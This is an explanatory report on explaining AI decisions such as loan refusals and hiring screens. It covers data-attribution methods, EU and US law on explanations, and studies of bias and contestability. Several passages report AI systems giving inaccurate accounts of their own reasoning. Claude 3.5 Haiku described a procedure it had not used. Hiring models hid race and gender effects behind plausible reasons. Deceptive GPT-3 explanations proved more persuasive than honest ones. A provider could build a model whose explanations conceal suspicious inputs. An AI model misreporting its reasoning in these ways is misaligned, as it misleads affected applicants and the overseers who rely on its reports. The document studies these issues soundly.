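*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) takes a more exact approach. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the output depends on the weight given to each training text, rather than estimating curvature at the end of training. It also keeps the random choices in training fixed, so it can predict how this particular model would have turned out, while earlier methods could predict only the average over many runs. It predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly.

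However, each output needs its own backward pass through the whole training run, which takes about as much computation as training the model. If the lender refused 1,000 applicants, explaining every refusal would take about as much computation as training the model 1,000 times. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual ones from them. The language model in that paper had only 92 million parameters.

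### Why these methods rarely explain a real decision

Outsiders usually can't run this analysis because companies often keep their training data private. Downloading a model's parameters isn't enough, since every method described here also needs candidate texts to score or search. A provider could run the analysis itself and publish the results, but nobody else could check whether it had left out embarrassing or unlicensed texts.

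Even an auditor with full access would find that influence is spread over many texts. In Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence, depending on the prompt. For OLMo, 1% of its 3.2 billion documents would be 32 million. An auditor could summarise what that many documents have in common, but could not point to one as the reason for a refusal.

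Later training stages make tracing harder. Only about 0.03% of the tokens in OLMo's training data come from the final stages, such as instruction training. Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, so their results concern how a model became able to produce a reply, not why the finished assistant produced that reply rather than another. STRIDE covers fine-tuning on examples but not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. If reinforcement learning made the lender's model stricter about missed payments, that change may not trace back to any document.

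The lender is in a better position if it fine-tuned the model on its own past decisions, because it has those files and can remove a whole group at once, such as every refusal that mentions a missed payment. It could run the bus driver's application on versions fine-tuned with and without the group, training several of each to separate the group's effect from chance. This takes a handful of fine-tuning runs and avoids the problem of 500 texts that each score 0. It would not show what the model learned about missed payments before the lender obtained it.

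## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A refused credit applicant's rights to an explanation depend on where the lender operates and how much of the decision it leaves to a model. Neither EU nor US credit law gives her the right to see the training texts that led the model to refuse her. Suppose the bus driver had applied first to a lender in Austria and then to one in the United States.

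### A refused phone contract: Case C-203/22

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, saying her credit standing was insufficient. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was in fact good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

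An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by not giving CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not properly justifying why it withheld that information. The court enforcing the decision was unsure what the company had to give her, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

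Its answer depends on two provisions of the GDPR:

- Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can usually ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.
- Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved in such a decision.

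The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they know how it was made, so it read Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case. The Court ruled that handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but it did not require this or say that one such comparison would always be enough.

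An Austrian lender could produce this kind of explanation by changing the bus driver's application and running the model again. The model refuses her real application in about 83% of runs. With the invented logit differences from earlier, it would refuse her in about 38% of runs if she had not missed the payment, and in about 45% if she had asked for 5,000 instead of 8,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that either change would probably have led to an approval, but it would need the probabilities or many repeated runs to establish this.

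The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 described a correct procedure that the model had not used. If a lender asked its model why the bus driver was refused and forwarded the reply without testing it, the letter could likewise give reasons the model had not used, even though the law requires the letter to be accurate.

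The ruling leaves open how much a company must do when even its developers don't fully understand the model. Data Protection Report, a legal commentary site, warns that showing how different data would have changed the result may take a lot of time and resources for such "black box" models, and that the explanation may still be approximate. For a one-word loan decision, rerunning the model with changed details takes little compute. Choosing which details to change is harder, because changing them one at a time would miss a case in which either of two details is enough for a refusal.

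### When a person signs off the decision

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but having an employee approve each refusal may not be enough for a lender to avoid it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that an agency's automated score can itself be the automated decision if a lender's choice depends decisively on it.

The employee must also have the training and authority to depart from the automated proposal, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by the Austrian social affairs ministry. Before the SCHUFA case, however, a common reading was that Article 22 did not apply if the employee's involvement ensured a review of the individual case, even if the employee tended to trust the machine too much.

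The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive fills part of this gap for loans. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It gives a consumer a right to an explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation has to be clear and comprehensible and cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review. The processing doesn't have to be the sole basis of the decision, so the bus driver could use this right even if a loan officer had made the final choice.

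### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that the logic of its assessment was a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the company, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant receives, which may be only part of the information.

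According to Data Protection Report, the ruling doesn't settle how an authority will keep the secret safe, how a company could appeal against disclosure, or whether the authority will have the expertise to understand what it receives. The last problem is more serious for a language model than for a traditional scorecard. An official can read a list of factors and weights, but could learn almost nothing from billions of parameters about why the model refused the bus driver. A lender that rents a closed model doesn't have the parameters to hand over, but it could provide the instructions it gave the model, the application, the output and the results of its tests.

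### Pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would reword Article 22 to say that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let companies refuse, or charge for, access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data.

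Neither change would remove the right to meaningful information in Article 15(1)(h), but the second could matter to refused applicants. Wendehorst and Dorffner expect many people to seek an explanation as the first step in a dispute, for example to support a claim for damages. A lender might then argue that such a request has little to do with data protection.

The draft was not law in August 2026. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported on 13 August that a European Parliament committee had not yet decided on it and that further negotiations seemed likely. SZA's *AI Omnibus*, a law firm briefing that dates from August or later, notes that neither the Parliament nor the Council had adopted a negotiating position. The current wording of Articles 15 and 22, as the Court interprets it, therefore still applied.

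### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets these conditions:

- **Who may ask:** a person affected by a decision that has legal effects or similarly significant effects on her, and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **Whom she asks:** the deployer, which in the bus driver's case is the lender, not the company that built the model.
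- **Which systems count:** high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure.
- **What she receives:** a clear and meaningful account of what part the AI system played in the decision, and of the decision's main elements.

Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. It also covers systems used in many decisions about jobs, education, public benefits, and health and life insurance.

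The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output. A recital, an explanatory note that precedes the articles, narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the phrase still covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR does, including in principle any use of the system that could materially influence the result. If the lender's model wrote a recommendation and a loan officer usually followed it, the lender would have to explain how much the recommendation influenced the decision.

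Some systems on the list aren't classed as high-risk because they only perform a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence decisions. The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies for this exception. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to systems that qualify, but that a deployer can't avoid Article 86 by claiming to have used a high-risk system only for minor tasks. The exception never covers systems that profile people, and judging an applicant's ability to repay from her personal data is profiling.

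Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the GDPR or the consumer credit directive entitles the bus driver to an equivalent explanation, she would have to rely on that law. Article 86 matters more in areas such as hiring, where a manager may choose between candidates after reading a model's ranking.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

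The dates for Article 86 appear to conflict. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act began to apply. But Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in Chapter III, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

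While the postponement was still a draft, the Commission addressed this question in slides circulated in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It said that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The final Regulation sets the starting date differently but postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds.

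The right to an explanation in Article 86 is probably unusable until 2 December 2027. The Commission's reading is the stronger one because the article requires a "high-risk AI system" listed in Annex III, and Article 6 gives that term its legal effect. A refused applicant could object that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists credit assessment. The Commission's slides don't bind anyone, and only a court can settle the point. According to Data Protection Report, the first question about the AI Act that a national court sent to the Court of Justice concerned a similar right to an explanation.

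Some applicants may have to wait until well after that date. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A system qualifies if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully in use before the deadline. If the Austrian lender started using its system in November 2027 and never changed the design significantly, the bus driver might have no right under Article 86 in 2030, whereas she would have one if the lender started using it in January 2028.

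*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that a member of the European Parliament calls this exemption "a loophole" and that a former negotiator of the Act warns that a hiring system could stay outside it indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not affect the GDPR, so the right that CK used still applies to older systems.

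Applicants also need to know that a model was involved. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, but this duty has been postponed too. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that Article 86 is not among the provisions for which the Act sets a maximum fine, though member states still have to provide effective penalties for breaking it.

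### What goes in the technical file

Article 86 concerns one decision. Annex IV concerns the system as a whole, and lists what a provider must put in its technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system or puts it into use. Several of its points bear on explanation:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters;
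- how the provider trained the system, and where the training data came from;
- how people will oversee the system, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs;
- how the provider tested the system's accuracy and robustness and looked for discriminatory effects.

The documentation is for regulators, and a refused applicant has no right to read it. The duty to prepare it is in Chapter III, so for credit systems that duty also starts on 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendments left the list in Annex IV unchanged. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they did let firms with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million use a simplified form, as smaller firms already could.

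Some of this wording fits a scorecard better than a language model. A provider can usefully state the relevance of each of a dozen weighted factors, but not of each of a model's billions of parameters. Annex IV doesn't prescribe a method for describing the general logic, and it doesn't require a circuit or an attribution graph. A provider that filed one would face the problem Mahale found, that reasonable changes in the analysis can lead to contradictory claims.

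### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty is the same whether a person, a scorecard or a language model made the decision.

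The lender must give its principal reasons. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

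In other ways, US law requires less than the Court of Justice does. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, according to the commentary, a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bus driver could therefore receive a lawful notice that lists only her payment history and her length of residence. The lender wouldn't have to tell her whether it would have approved a smaller loan.

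For scorecards, the commentary describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose she gets 20 points for payment history, where those applicants average 45, and 10 points for length of residence, where they average 25. Payment history is the first reason, with a shortfall of 25 points, and length of residence is the second, with a shortfall of 15. The lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results.

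This is a form of input attribution that uses barely successful applicants as the baseline. A language model doesn't award points for each factor, so the lender would have to estimate each factor's effect by changing the application or computing attribution scores. Different methods and baselines can rank different factors first, and Regulation B doesn't specify which to use for a language model.

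In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated that a lender can't excuse vague or missing reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. The Bureau also warned that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that the lender must be able to check their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that reason doesn't reflect the real one.

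Circulars set out the Bureau's reading of the law, and the Bureau can withdraw them, as it did with dozens of other guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give accurate and specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

### Matching the duties to the methods

These laws mostly concern how an organisation reached its decision and what part the model played in it. They were not written with attribution graphs or sparse autoencoders in mind.

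| Duty | What it concerns | Methods that could help |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision process, including how the model used the person's data | Rerunning the model on changed applications |
| Consumer credit directive | The decision process and the effect of the automated part | Changed applications, records of how staff used the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Records of how often staff departed from the output, changed applications |
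| AI Act, Annex IV | The system in general | Tests on many applications, records of design and training |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | Changed applications, attribution scores with a stated baseline |

Interpretability methods can't supply everything in the table. No analysis of the model would show whether the loan officer read its recommendation, or whether the lender automatically refuses everyone who has lived at an address for less than a year. To comply with Article 86 in particular, the lender needs good records of its own procedure as well as tests of the model.

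None of the five duties expressly requires an account of the model's internal computation for one output. The Court's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" comes closest, but reading it to include the steps inside the model is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment. The Court rejected a detailed description of every step and wanted an explanation that helps a person contest the decision. Showing how changes to the application affect the output serves that purpose more directly than a graph of features, and the lender can do it without access to the model's parameters.

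Internal evidence could still help a lender check that the reasons it gives are true. Suppose a test shows that changing the bus driver's postcode alters the result. The model might be using the postcode as a sign of local house prices or of ethnic origin, and using it as a sign of ethnic origin would raise a question of unlawful discrimination. An attribution graph might reveal an intermediate feature for ethnic origin, as one did for preeclampsia in the medical example, and the lender could then test that feature's effect. Finding no such feature would prove little, because the graph might have missed it.

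Regulators can ask for more than applicants can. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations relating to them. This power mainly covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The regulation doesn't specify what an explanation must contain, so the AI Office could ask for internal evidence in an investigation. A bank that built its lending system on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead.

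## Whether an affected person can use the explanation

A lender can send the bus driver an accurate explanation that she can't use. She might want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time, and each requires different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as information that gives a person a basis for demanding that someone revoke a decision. Evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough, because it should trigger a review. To get a different answer next time, she needs to know what she can change.

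The same fact rarely helps a person both contest a decision and get a better one next time. If the model refused a loan applicant because of her ethnic origin, she has strong grounds to contest the decision but nothing to change. If a request for £5,000 would have succeeded, she can ask for that amount next time, but this doesn't give her grounds for a complaint. She and the lender may both want her next application to succeed, but the lender may prefer that she doesn't find a mistake in the last decision.

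### Whether people understand explanations

Eidt and Feldhus built ELIA, a website meant to make interpretability results easier to read. It analyses a 7-billion-parameter model with heatmaps, circuit graphs and other methods, and a second model describes each display in plain language. The 18 computer science students who tested it rated the heatmaps lowest for ease of use. They also answered three multiple-choice questions on each of three pages. Students with little experience of language models got 95% right, those with some experience got 98%, and the most experienced got everything right.

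The scores show that these students could read the displays with help. Every student had the written descriptions when answering the questions, so the study can't show how much the descriptions contributed. The students also relied frequently on the person running the session, and the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them. A refused applicant would have no such guide and probably no training in computer science. The students also didn't have to notice that the model had made a mistake.

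Simpler explanations don't reliably improve understanding either. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications with an AI system's help reported lower understanding when the system told them what change to the application would have altered its answer. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested similar explanations on people estimating house prices and did not confirm the benefits for understanding and trust that earlier studies had found. Both studies tested people who were using an AI system's output, and a loan applicant, who has more at stake, might read an explanation more carefully.

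### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Before the bus driver can contest a refusal, she has to suspect it is wrong, and an explanation can make her less suspicious. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

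| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations), but only three of the explanations contained contradictions.

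The explanations also discouraged further questions. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65.3% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 27.6% if they saw one. A fluent refusal letter could likewise discourage an applicant with a good case from asking questions.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to judge headlines and trivia with help from GPT-3, a model that is now very old. Its deceptive explanations persuaded people more than its honest ones. People found an explanation less credible when its reasons didn't support its conclusion.

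Explanations can help readers who have what they need to check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, 40% of which were wrong. When ChatGPT-5's answer was wrong, people who saw only the answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw the model's explanation. People who saw explanations also agreed more often with the correct answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only answers. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large.

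The same team found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In an experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI system's answer, then barely changed, to 48.8%, when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In another experiment, with 100 people, written explanations did not improve accuracy beyond the level reached with the answer alone.

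Unlike a logic question, a refusal letter usually doesn't contain everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. The bus driver can confirm that she missed a payment, but not that the model gave it the weight stated in the letter. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helped someone overturn a decision, so they are only indirect evidence about contesting one.

### Hiring decisions and the reasons models gave

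In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a case in which reading the explanations would not have exposed the problem. They gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. The versions of a résumé differed only in names and pronouns, which suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

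With short prompts, interview rates were nearly equal across groups. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

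The largest gaps were about 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a different study in which language models disadvantaged Black and female-associated names. An employer therefore can't assume which group its system favours and has to test it.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none when they looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and gave her transferable government experience as the reason. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation would look reasonable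 to a candidate who saw only that one.

### Removing the difference inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they set the amount of each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

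new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction with its length scaled to 1, and b is the midpoint. If the averages along the race direction were 3 for one group and −1 for the other, b would be 1, and every résumé would get a value of 1 along that direction. The researchers made this change at every token in every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White university. Because the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts about decisions, this is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race contributed to the gap. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

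Evidence that names affect a model's decisions explains a pattern across many candidates much better than it explains one rejection. Suppose a model selects 45 of 100 résumés for interview when they have Black-sounding names, and 34 when the same résumés have White-sounding names. If no résumé did better with a White-sounding name, 11 of the 66 candidates rejected under that name would have got an interview under the other. The remaining 55 would have been rejected under either name. The 11-point gap shows that names affected some decisions, but it doesn't identify which candidates were affected.

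To find out whether the name mattered for one candidate, the employer has to run that candidate's résumé with a different name, several times if the answers vary. The internal edit is less suitable because, in the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. A rejected candidate who gets an interview after the edit may have benefited only from that general rise.

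### "With this changed, you would have been accepted"

Changing one candidate's name and running the model again gives a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. In lending, an example is "with an income £5,000 higher, you would have been approved". Software usually looks for the smallest such change.

If either a missed payment or a recent move is enough for the lending model to refuse an application, deleting only one of the two phrases changes nothing. A search that changes one detail at a time therefore finds no explanation, but a search that also tries pairs finds that deleting both phrases gets an approval. This tells the bus driver that staying at her address for another year won't be enough by itself. The smallest change that works thus distinguishes this model from one that refuses only applicants with both phrases, although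 the Shapley values are the same for both models.

With the same model, someone who contests mistakes one at a time may fail to change the decision. Suppose the missed payment and the recent move are both mistakes in the lender's file. The bus driver complains about the payment, and the lender corrects it, reruns the model and truthfully replies that the mistake made no difference. She then complains separately about the address. If the lender tests that correction against the original file, with the payment mistake still in it, she gets the same reply. Both complaints fail, although correcting both mistakes together would have got her the loan.

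Huang and Grote describe discrimination with the same structure. A rejected candidate might still fail if she were white or if she were a man, but succeed if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test changes to combinations of characteristics as well as to each one alone. Three characteristics with one alternative each require 7 tests, and ten require 1,023.

An affected person can find some errors without a counterfactual explanation. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. The applicant would notice the error if a counterfactual happened to mention that ratio, but the bank could more easily show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

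Other errors take specialist knowledge to recognise. Suppose a health model predicts that a vegan man will suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation "if you were not vegan, the prediction would be different" helps him only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

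Someone who wants a different answer next time needs to know about a change they can make. "If you were three years younger" is useless to them. Changing one detail in real life also often changes others. If the bus driver took a better-paid job to raise her income, her next application would also show that she had only just started it. A counterfactual that changes only her income doesn't test how the model would respond to both changes together.

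The lender should also check any change that the model itself suggests. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models on simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. They ran each model on every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. When they asked the models for any change that would work, the models usually gave one far larger than necessary. When asked to change a house's details so that it would count as expensive, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

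When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task. In the lending case, a model might suggest that the bus driver triple her income if it isn't asked for the smallest change, or that she borrow £7,900 if it is, which might lead to another refusal. Newer models may do better.

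### Obstacles outside the method

Many organisations that use a model can't look inside it. Karvonen and Marks measured the gaps in commercial models by sending them résumés, but they made their internal edit only on models with public parameters. An employer that rents a closed model can run the same name test but depends on the provider for anything further. A rejected candidate usually can't run the test because she doesn't have the employer's prompt.

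An organisation that has to explain a decision can usually pick the method whose result suits it, whether or not it uses attribution scores. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, even the simplest statement for an affected person differed between 39.5% of pairs of defensible analyses, and a more detailed statement differed between 66.0%. The affected person could not tell that another analysis gave a different result.

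The organisation can also choose which counterfactual to give, since many are true at once. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, who would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, but also if he were white. The employer could tell him only about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if it is not the smallest change that would have got him the job. Other philosophers call such selective explanation "explanation hacking".

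A provider could go further and build a model whose explanations look innocent. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that a provider could design the model so that a suspicious input, such as age, gets an attribution score of zero. When a model gives its reasons in writing, this kind of design may not be necessary, because the hiring models left race and gender out of their reasons without being told to hide them.

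The model may also be only one part of how a decision is made. A loan officer can misuse a sound recommendation or correct a bad one, and another program may have filtered the applications first. Huang and Grote accept that this makes contesting a decision harder, and they limit their analysis to fully automated decisions.

### Audits and appeals as alternatives

Some critics think that rules for the whole system would serve people better than individual explanations. The philosophers whom Huang and Grote discuss propose assessing a model's effects on society, or having independent institutions establish its safety, as they do for medicines. They argue that explanations are expensive, that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use them, and that organisations rarely have to explain human decisions in such detail.

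The hiring experiments support this view, because a test with paired résumés revealed the gap, which no candidate could have discovered from one rejection letter. If an employer found and fixed such a gap, every later candidate would benefit, including those who would never have complained.

But an audit can miss the problem. The same models looked almost unbiased in the short tests used by earlier researchers, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have approved them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a survey that found audits of hiring tools to be inconsistent and often insufficient. *Invisible Filters* adds that vendors often claimed to reduce bias without providing evidence or useful documentation.

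Even a thorough audit may not help an individual loan applicant. A model can treat two groups equally on average and still refuse one applicant because of her ethnic origin or a mistake in her file. Huang and Grote's main reply to the critics is that replacing explanations with checks on the whole system takes away people's ability to act on their own behalf.

An appeal lets the applicant act, but its value depends on the reviewer. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Reviewers might decide more fairly if they had information about the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports fairer parole decisions in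 a study of 48 people who saw such information. The researchers simulated the information with random numbers, so the study tests how people respond to warnings about bias but not whether anyone can produce accurate warnings.

Job seekers seem to want several of these protections. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked 1,919 people in the United States to repeatedly choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly assigned features.

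| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| Candidates can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Candidates can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Candidates get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

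Participants valued an explanation nearly twice as much as an audit and slightly less than an appeal. The choices were hypothetical, every feature was free, and participants weren't told how good the explanation or the appeal would be. The results show which features people want, but those may not protect them best.

Explanations and appeals also work better together, because an applicant who doesn't know what went wrong has little to put in an appeal. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose a limited number of changes for the organisation to test, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This makes it harder for the organisation to choose only convenient explanations. The process costs money, and too many tests could let someone copy the model or infer private information. But three tests would be enough for the bus driver to check the missed payment, the recent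 move and both together.
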